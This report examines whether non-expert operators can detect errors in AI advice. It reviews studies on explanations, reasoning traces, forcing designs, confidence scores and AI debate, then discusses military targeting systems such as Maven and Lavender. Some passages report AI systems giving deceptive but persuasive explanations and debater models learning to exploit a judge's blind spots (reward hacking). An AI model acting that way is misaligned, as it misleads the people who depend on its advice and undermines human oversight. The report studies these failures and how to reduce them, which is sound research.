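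The paper's significance tests compare each other group only with the group that read two-sided arguments. Two of the twelve comparisons of people's judgements were significant at the usual threshold. Compared with that group, people who saw only answers had lower odds of a correct judgement (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032), and people who read one-sided justifications had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. In a simpler comparison of the percentages, the confidence intervals for both differences include zero. For example, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with two-sided arguments than with answers alone, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

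The paper also does not test its claim that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

### What familiarity and a sense of understanding changed

Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Their accuracy was as follows:

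| | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The reasoning trace did best on problems that people could not solve, which most closely match an untrained operator's position. It also had the lowest share of wrong answers among those accepted (43.9%, against 45.9% for two-sided arguments), but the differences between the top three formats are too small to mean much. The one-sided justification, which resembles what people get when they ask a chatbot to justify its answer, helped least on these problems.

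Two-sided arguments had the worst result among people who said they knew the solution. A list of possible mistakes may have made them doubt a sound judgement. In the paper's example, a correctly solved integral, the arguments against the answer are mostly warnings that someone could have mishandled a step. A model can write such warnings about any calculation. However, participants rarely claimed to know a solution, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

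After each judgement, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the model that wrote the justifications had been given only the problem and the final answer, not DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The paper's percentages make it possible to work out how this sense of understanding was related to acceptance in the group that read traces:

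| | Trace seemed helpful | Accepted | Trace seemed unhelpful | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 62 | 55 (89%) | 38 | 20 (53%) |
| 100 wrong answers | 51 | 43 (84%) | 49 | 11 (22%) |

People accepted nearly all the answers whose traces they rated helpful, including 43 of 51 wrong ones. But a helpful rating was only a weak sign that the answer was right, since people gave it to the traces for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Most of the errors people caught came with traces they rated unhelpful. People rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

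The traces may have contained useful signs of trouble. A raw trace often includes false starts and second thoughts, and a reader who cannot follow the chemistry can still notice that the text goes round in circles. A summary removes many of these signs. This would fit the lower d' for summaries, although that difference is well within chance. It would also matter in practice because, as Palod and colleagues point out, the leading AI companies generally show users a summary and not the trace itself. (A hesitant text can still be an unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer.)

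### Good arguments for false claims

Fluent explanations can also change what people believe about the world. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry and colleagues (2024) measured this using news headlines in an experiment with 1,192 people, who each contributed 20 observations. When an AI wrongly labelled a headline true or false, people's beliefs moved further towards the wrong label if it came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

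The comparison with honest explanations is harder to interpret because someone who already believes a true headline has little room to believe it more. An honest explanation can therefore have a smaller effect without being less convincing. Comparing false labels with and without explanations avoids this problem and is more relevant to an operator, who receives a recommendation either way.

Explanations were less credible when their reasons did not logically support the label. Readers can sometimes notice this without knowing the subject. For example, an untrained operator can see that "the truck is parked under trees, so it is a launcher" is a poor argument. But "only launchers carry a rail like this, and the truck carries one, so it is a launcher" is logically valid. The mistake is in the premises, so the operator would have to know about vehicles to reject it.

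### When several explanations agree

A system can also provide several written assessments of the same case, which may look like independent confirmation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details, and then from both together. Three car experts determined the right answers. Participants had to accept or override the combined assessment, which was right for 75% of the cars.

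Written explanations did not measurably change how often participants overrode wrong advice, but they raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants' ability to distinguish right advice from wrong, measured by d', rose from 0.27 to 0.35, an increase smaller than its standard error.

Half the participants also saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details. When the two assessments agreed, displaying them had a large effect:

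| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Separate assessments shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |

Participants seem to have treated agreement between the separate assessments as proof that the combined advice was right. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. The assessments could also share mistakes, because one model had produced them all. When the assessments conflicted, displaying them made almost no difference to what advice people accepted. Each written explanation covered only one kind of data, so nothing on the screen explained the conflict.

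In a real system, disagreement might well be a sign of error, and people might learn this from experience, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. An operator could still face a similar display, such as two texts from the same model, one about the truck's appearance and the other about its movements. If the model treats launchers as likely in the area, that could influence both texts.

### Contradictions and links to sources

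Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of a language model's answers to general-knowledge questions help people rely on the correct ones. They first asked people to think aloud while using a model, then ran an experiment to test the features that had seemed to matter. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. However, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, such as contradictory statements.

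People can notice a contradiction without domain expertise, much as non-experts in the bird experiment noticed that three pictures showed different species. But they can't catch an error this way if its explanation is consistent. If newer models contradict themselves less often, a larger share of their errors will come with consistent explanations, and readers who have learned to look for contradictions may find those errors more convincing.

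In one experiment, clickable links to sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Yet Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked a source in only 22–28% of cases, and that the experimenters had checked beforehand that the sources contained correct information. A person who opened a link beside a wrong answer would therefore find material that contradicted it.

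Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sources than from their content. This could explain why people relied more on right answers, but it doesn't explain as well why they relied less on wrong ones, which also came with reputable links. The people who clicked the links are a more likely explanation. If so, the benefit depends on people opening good sources and understanding them, which may be harder outside an experiment. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found in 2023 that about a quarter of the citations in four AI search engines did not support the sentence they accompanied. Warren and colleagues still list invented references among the weaknesses of language models.

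### Evidence beside the explanation

In their own fact-checking experiment, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the explanation. They asked 208 crowdworkers to assess a small language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and could open two documents the model had relied on.

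One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second group also read reasons for the verdict, and the third read reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

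Participants could distinguish right from wrong verdicts fairly well, but the written explanations barely helped them do so. The small differences between the groups were not significant. Some participants found the reasons for uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

Warren and colleagues attribute people's ability to assess the verdicts to the evidence. This is plausible, because participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. But everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The claims may also have been easier to judge than science problems. And people who chose to do more research hadn't necessarily recognised an error, since a careful person might choose it even when the verdict was right.

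Having the documents on the screen seems to have made people more likely to read them. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three never opened any. But written explanations made people less likely to open them all. Among people who saw only the verdict and certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for uncertainty.

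Reading fewer documents did not measurably harm their decisions. The explanations quoted or summarised the relevant passages, and the researchers had edited some of them to make sure they covered the intended points. Readers could therefore learn much of the documents' content without opening them. An explanation that left out or misquoted a key passage would be more dangerous, because people who relied on it would be less likely to see the original.

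Some participants also judged documents by their style. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told people to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable, but these participants tried to guess where a document came from by its format and language, and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A language model can easily put numbers in its explanations, so this habit could make an unsound explanation more convincing.

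The moderate correlation reported between trust and reliance in this experiment is doubtful. It is positive across all participants but negative within each of the three groups. The two results can hardly both be correct, because average trust did not differ measurably between the groups.

### What a non-expert can check in a source

A link helps only if the reader opens it, finds the relevant passage, and can judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is reliable. In the windmill example, according to one document, a turbine on a good site could within three years generate as much energy as it took to build. A reader needs little special knowledge to see that this contradicts the claim.

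Some claims about the truck would be just as easy to check. If the system's written explanation mentions a report of launchers in the area on Tuesday, the operator can open the report and compare the place and date. This check could reveal that the model had misread the date or invented the report. An officer, having read many such reports, may even be better at it than an image analyst.

But suppose the explanation describes the shape on the roof as a launch rail and links to a photograph of a real launcher in an official recognition manual. The operator still has to decide whether two metal shapes, perhaps seen from different angles and in different light, are the same kind of object, a judgement the operator lacks the training to make. In the bird experiment, genuine photographs of the wrong species misled even experts.

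## Interface designs and training that help non-experts find errors

An operator who can't tell a launch rail from a crane won't gain that skill from a better explanation. Researchers have therefore tried changing what operators do with the system's advice, for example making them answer first, showing them the case against the system's label, or having them practise on its mistakes. Such measures can reduce overreliance just by making people suspicious of all advice, so how much correct advice they reject also matters.

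### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that interrupt operators before they quickly accept the AI's advice and give them a reason to look at the explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

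Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "forcing" designs, which withhold the AI's suggestion at first, with 199 online participants. Each question showed a photograph of a meal, and participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another.

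| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so participants must have answered correctly less often when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, participants answered correctly in about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72% of the cases where the AI was right with the ordinary displays, and in about 67% with forcing. If we treat these as acceptance rates for correct advice, discrimination (d') rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the bias c from about −0.5 to −0.2. Participants became more cautious and probably somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, although the gain in d' is less than twice its standard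 error. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Most people know something about food, and participants working without help found the right ingredient four times as often as they would have by guessing. Forcing gave them a chance to use that knowledge, but an untrained operator who has to label the truck before seeing the advice is guessing. Many of the experiments described earlier also made participants answer first, and people still switched to the advice when it was wrong.

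Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. People may also resist these designs. In the food experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a display, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

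### Evidence for and against each possibility

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that systems should stop recommending an answer and then justifying it. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the operator chooses a possibility to examine, such as "launcher" or "lorry", and the system shows the evidence for and against it. This is meant to help people compare the advice with alternatives.

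Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called weight of evidence. For a possible answer h and a feature x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the answer, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose that 50% of launchers and 5% of other trucks have a long metal object on the roof, while 20% of launchers and 80% of other trucks travel without escort vehicles. For an unescorted truck with such an object, the object has a weight of log(10) = 2.3 and the missing escort has a weight of log(0.25) = −1.4. If the two features are independent for each kind of truck, together they multiply the odds that the truck is a launcher by 2.5. If one truck in five in the area is a launcher, the probability rises from 20% to only 38%.

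A display designed to support the label might have shown the roof and left out the escort. An officer with no training in aerial images may well know whether launchers travel alone, and so can judge the evidence about the escort. But the officer can't correct the 2.3 if the system has mistaken a crane for a launch rail.

Le and colleagues asked lay participants whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Some saw a recommendation with the evidence behind it, while others saw the evidence for all three price ranges and no recommendation. The second group made better decisions and accepted less wrong advice, but also rejected slightly more right advice. This looks like a real improvement in telling right advice from wrong, but the researchers chose house prices because lay people know something about them. The participants also relied more on the displayed evidence and less on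 their own knowledge, which would be risky if the evidence were unsound. To deal with irrelevant evidence, Le and colleagues suggest letting a domain expert decide how much each feature matters. For instance, a clinician would ignore dense hair in an image of a possible skin cancer.

In *Can Less Be More?* (2025), de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared experts and novices by asking 11 physicians and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. Each participant used one system that recommended a diagnosis and treatment, and another that gave feedback on possibilities the participant proposed. The effect of changing systems did not differ significantly between the two groups. According to the paper's text, the novices' accuracy on wrong-advice cases suffered more when the system made no recommendation (d = 0.57, p = 0.211), but a note under the results table gives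 the plus and minus signs the opposite meaning, which would turn the novices' loss into a gain. The experiment is weak evidence in either direction because it had so few participants and only a handful of wrong-advice cases for each.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Language models can also write arguments for and against an answer, but in the experiment with exam problems, these arguments helped people no more than a raw reasoning trace.

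### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

A calibrated confidence score lets an operator act sensibly without interpreting the image. If a label is right with probability p, and wrongly accepting it is k times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the operator should accept only when

p > k / (1 + k)

For k = 9, the threshold is 90%. Suppose that out of 100 labels, 50 have a score of 98% and 50 have a score of 62%, so about 80 are right, as in the earlier truck example. An operator who accepts only the labels with high scores accepts 49 right labels and 1 wrong one, and rejects 31 right ones. This operator's d' is about 1.9, compared with 0.5 for the operator who read explanations. However, a program could apply the same rule, so the operator contributes nothing to finding the errors.

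People don't necessarily follow such a rule. One of the ordinary displays in the food experiment also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this display and a plain explanation.

The scores can also be wrong. Developers calibrate them on test images, and the scores may no longer match the system's accuracy when there is a new camera, snow or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that the calibration of image classifiers generally gets worse as the images differ more from the training data. Some systems therefore warn about unfamiliar inputs. A common method compares the network's internal description of a new image with those of the training images, and warns the operator if none is similar. The operator can understand the warning without domain expertise, but it indicates only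 that the image is unusual. A folded crane that closely resembles the launch rails in the training images would not trigger it.

### Passing doubtful cases to an expert

In the example, an operator can refer the 50 images with low-scoring labels to an image analyst instead of rejecting the labels. If the analyst is right 95% of the time, about 96 or 97 of the 100 final decisions will be right. The analyst would get 95 right by examining all 100 images, so referring only those 50 halves the analyst's work without reducing accuracy.

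Referral can't catch errors when the system's score is high and the operator has no doubts, so the one wrong label with a high score still gets through. Referral also depends on an analyst being available in time. If conditions change and the system gives most images low scores, the analyst's queue will grow just when the operator most needs an answer.

### Practice on the system's mistakes

Training could give operators knowledge of the system in place of domain expertise. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried this in *To Err Is AI!* with 234 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 80% of the time and used LIME to highlight influential words. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants worked through eight practice cases, and the AI's advice was wrong in half of them. In each case, participants corrected the highlighting, said whether the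 advice was right, and then learned the answer.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after disagreeing (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

After practice, participants were less likely to follow right advice and no better at resisting wrong advice. Before practice, those who disagreed with the AI switched to right advice about as often as to wrong advice (38% and 36%), so they could barely tell the two apart. The rate of switching to right advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, when the practice began with the AI's mistakes.

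The practice may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues compared the changes across all groups, including one that had done eight ordinary cases instead, and found no significant difference. People may have been tired, since the session took 51 minutes on average. The AI's high error rate during the practice could also have made it seem less accurate than it was, although participants were already underestimating it. They thought it was right in about 58% of cases before and after the practice.

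The practice also didn't teach people which kinds of hotel reviews the AI gets wrong, only that it can be wrong. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong had more success in 2023, when they told people how an AI behaved on particular groups of cases, in tasks that included classifying satellite images. These descriptions could help people spot the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

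A description of where the system often fails has to use terms the operator can apply. Someone who can't recognise a crane from above can't use "often wrong about folded cranes", but could probably use "often wrong about trucks on building sites", because most people can recognise a building site. Someone who knows about vehicles has to find the pattern first, and the description won't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

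### Debate before a less informed judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The idea is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. If one system argued that the truck was a launcher, its opponent might point to a hinge in the metal object, or to a picture taken last week of the same truck on a building site.

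In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't see. Two copies of a language model that had the story debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. A program marked their quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly. Other judges had either a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, or no help.

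| Accuracy | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge has the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| Language-model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The researchers selected the 21 human judges from 30 people after training. The figure for people who had the story comes from an earlier study. In tests with model judges, Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

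These judges lacked the story, which is only partly like lacking expertise. They could read well, so verified quotations gave them the information they were missing. If a story says that the captain burned a letter, anyone can see that he didn't post it. The untrained operator has the whole image but can't interpret it, and a quotation can't identify the metal object. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters and judges differed only in access to information. They also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

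Later experiments have come closer to testing people who lack expertise. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 over several hundred sessions. The debaters could cite reference sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Each claim took about 11 minutes, far longer than an operator with a queue of images could spend on each one.

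However, the single adviser is a weak comparison because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. When it contradicted participants, they switched to its answer in 75% of cases if it was right and 51% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their accuracy still fell because more of them had started out right than wrong, so there were more correct answers to lose. An adviser that recommended the answer it rated most likely would probably have been right much more often, and the experiment doesn't show that debate would beat it.

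Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used no hidden text, so the debaters' only advantage was their general abilities. Non-experts chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

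The 16-point gain is less impressive than it seems. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had made sure that about half the participants held a false general belief about the topic. If a debate had only made everyone unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is roughly 48% to 68%, which includes chance. Confidence-weighted votes of small groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

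Judges' own confidence could help decide which cases to pass to an expert, but how well this works depends on the evidence they have. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges saw verified quotations, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate and covered 65% of the questions. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were only 75% accurate and made up just over a quarter of the total.

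Experiments in which weaker language models judge stronger ones suggest when debate fails. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed judges a whole programming problem or logic puzzle and a proposed solution. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions (by 7 to 10 percentage points) and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A single criticism helped nearly as much as a full debate. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to take its objections on trust instead of checking them. If people behave similarly, an operator would benefit from the objection about last week's building site, which is easy to check, but could only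 take the critic's word that launch rails never have hinges.

The truth also does not always have the advantage in a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models find it harder to learn to convince a judge of a true solution than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions they held to be true, which helps the judge when the model is right. But if both debaters are copies of a model that mistakes the crane for a launch rail, the better argument may well be the one for "launcher".

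### Better discrimination or more caution

Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires users to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Interface designs and training affect these two steps differently, and most still require domain expertise at some point.

| Remedy | Effect on discrimination | Main cost | Where domain expertise is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
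| Answering first or waiting | Probably some gain on a familiar task, along with more caution | Time, and some right advice rejected | The operator |
| Evidence for each possibility | Gain for house prices, unclear for fractures | Effort, and slightly more right advice rejected | Whoever decides which evidence matters |
| Confidence threshold | Gain if the scores are calibrated | Right advice below the threshold | Whoever labelled the test images |
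| Referral | Gain on the cases referred | The expert's time | The expert who receives the case |
| Practice with feedback | None found, and less reliance on right advice | Training time | Whoever identifies the system's mistakes |
| Debate | Large gain with verified quotations, uncertain without them | Several minutes per case | Whoever produced the evidence that debaters cite |

Having users answer before they see the AI's advice mostly helps them act on what they already know. A confidence threshold instead sorts the cases for the operator, who then only has to act on the result. Practice on hotel reviews changed how people acted but did not improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

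In several rows of the table, experts can contribute before anyone uses the system. Image analysts can label the test pictures that developers use for calibration and describe the conditions in which the system mistakes cranes for launchers. An operator can then use this work at night, when no analyst is on duty. But if an enemy introduces a new decoy that looks like an ordinary launcher, neither the scores nor the descriptions will reflect it until an analyst recognises it and the developers retest the system.

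## What operators of military decision-support systems can see and check

In an army, an untrained operator would rarely have to judge the truck alone. Image analysts, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander usually handle a recommendation before anyone attacks, and one of them may notice an error that the others can't see. A commander who can't tell a launch rail from a crane can still make a good decision if somebody earlier in the process could tell them apart and had time to look.

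### From the sensor to the commander

The table gives a simplified version of the process. Practice differs between armed forces, and one person may do several of these jobs.

| Step | Who acts | What they know | What the software shows them | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone crews, satellite operators | Sensors, weather, viewing angles | Images with a time and place | What the truck is for |
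| Fusion | Intelligence analysts | How reliable each source is | Images, intercepted signals and reports on one map | That all the reports concern the same truck, if software matched them |
| Detection | Image analysts | What equipment looks like from above | A box around the truck, a label, perhaps a confidence score | Why the software chose the label |
| Nomination | Targeting officers | The operation's priorities, the available weapons | A target record with a location, a category and supporting intelligence | That the category is right and up to date |
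| Legal review | Military lawyers | The law of war, the rules of engagement | The record and an estimate of civilian harm | The facts in the record |
| Approval | A commander | The purpose of the operation and its risks | A summary and a recommendation | Nearly everything above |

US doctrine separates two checks on a proposed target. Intelligence staff vet it by assessing whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. The command then validates it by deciding whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the operation. A lawyer can advise that a missile launcher is a lawful target without being able to tell whether a particular truck is one. In a March 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Pentagon of sidelining the lawyers who give commanders independent advice, according to her office's *At Hearing, Warren Blasts Pentagon For Sidelining Military Lawyers, Endangering Civilians*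 (2026). If she is right, validation suffers, but a mislabeled target could get through even with every lawyer in place.

The people with the most authority are therefore furthest from the original evidence. This isn't new, and older methods had their own faults. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how US staff plan air strikes in a 72-hour cycle, with about 24 hours spent developing and nominating targets. Staff have recently done most of this work in Excel and PowerPoint. Different headquarters end up with different versions of the same list, and such errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. A single shared record would prevent these mismatches, but any error in it would reach every headquarters.

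### Maven and the smaller targeting team

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now also combines images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units in a display that users can arrange for their own jobs. Once a person approves a target, the system can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit.

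Use of Maven has spread quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested it in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but they report that the Corps had made Maven central to its targeting by 2022. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in a region or field) had licences for it. Few of these users are likely to be trained image analysts.

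The best-known figure about Maven is that 20 people in the corps did targeting work that had required about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This figure compares labour, not how often each team picked the wrong target. The absence of the 2,000 does little harm if most of them spent their time copying coordinates between systems, but it could do a lot if many of them also knew something about the targets.

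An error in a record is more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people handle it. Suppose a record wrongly describes a building, and each person who handles it independently has a 20% chance of noticing. If ten people handle it, the probability that all of them miss the error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If only two people handle it, the probability is 64%. A specialist who notices nine in ten such errors would miss it only 10% of the time, so losing that specialist would do about as much damage as losing all ten of the others. In practice, the benefit of having more people is probably smaller, because people who read the same outdated record tend to make the same mistake.

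The US military has lost many of the specialists who helped check its targets. Michigan Public (2026) describes teams that helped commanders plan targets, made sure that these were military sites, and drew up "no strike" lists that included schools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90%. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he did so against the advice of senior officers, though the Pentagon may partly restore the programme. A letter from lawmakers including Crow and Warren blames the administration for defunding the work, but also cites the Pentagon's inspector general, who found that hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had slowed it.

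Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human image analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then. If the gap persists, a commander who replaces analysts with Maven gets faster answers that are more often wrong, and can't tell from the screen which ones are wrong.

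Speed also limits what the remaining people can do. In 2024 Probasco reported that the corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to compare a label with a clear picture, if the person can interpret the picture, but not to open several intelligence reports and decide whether they concern the same truck.

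### Labels, scores and summaries

A military system can produce a label for an object, a score for a person or a written summary, and each needs a different check.

When a system labels the truck a launcher, the truck is at least visible in the image, so an analyst can identify it independently.

Operators have no such picture to check when the system scores how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The system may derive the score from phone contacts, movements and changes of address, and its explanation could be that a man replaced his phone three times in a year. Any operator can understand that, but its value as evidence depends on how many civilians do the same. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 men in a city belong to an armed group, and the system flags 90% of the members and 2% of everyone else. It flags 1,800 members and 1,960 other men, so more than half of those it flags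 are not members. An operator who opens one man's file sees that he replaced his phone three times, but not that the system flagged 1,960 men who aren't members. To judge the score, the operator would need to know about local life and the system's error rates.

Some systems also include a language model. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. When a language model summarizes reports, a reader who opens those reports can catch a wrong date, but is much less likely to notice a report that the summary left out. A summary can also leave out uncertainty. If an image label with a score of 62% becomes "a launcher was observed near the bridge", the commander doesn't see the one figure that could have prompted a second look, and the sentence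 reads as though a person saw the launcher.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Military systems that score people came to public attention during Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. Abraham also quotes a book he attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book suggests that such a system could use signs like being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often.

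The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% to be correct. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had flagged a person.

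Checking a target's sex can reveal that the system has picked a woman, which officers considered an obvious error because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The check can't distinguish a fighter from a man with the same nickname, a police officer whose calls resemble a fighter's, or someone who has inherited a fighter's phone. Whether a person is listed also depends on where the army sets the threshold, and an officer who receives a name doesn't know whether it would have been on last week's list.

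The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement that the *Guardian* published, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial is hard to accept in full. The *Guardian* also reported on a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200 explained how his team had used machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas commanders, rank them and set a threshold. He said that people made the decisions. The operation he described took place in 2021, so the talk doesn't confirm what happened later.

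The two accounts of the 20 seconds differ partly because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did early in the war, mostly in cases of suspected junior militants. Six anonymous officers also can't establish how long a typical approval took. Records of how long each analyst spent on a name and which sources they opened could settle the question, but the military has not published any.

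The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In 2023, the Israeli military's website described it as a tool for producing targets quickly, with the goal of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That would be a good goal if the person identified the target before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise, automation bias can also produce a complete match, and the military could not tell whether the match came from bias or accuracy.

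### What makes checking harder than in a clinic

Unlike the patients in the X-ray experiments, an enemy often tries to deceive. Matviyuk told Air Force Times, in an interview about Ukraine's drones, that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Decoys cause the system to mistake fakes for real targets, and a good decoy may even get a higher confidence score than a real launcher.

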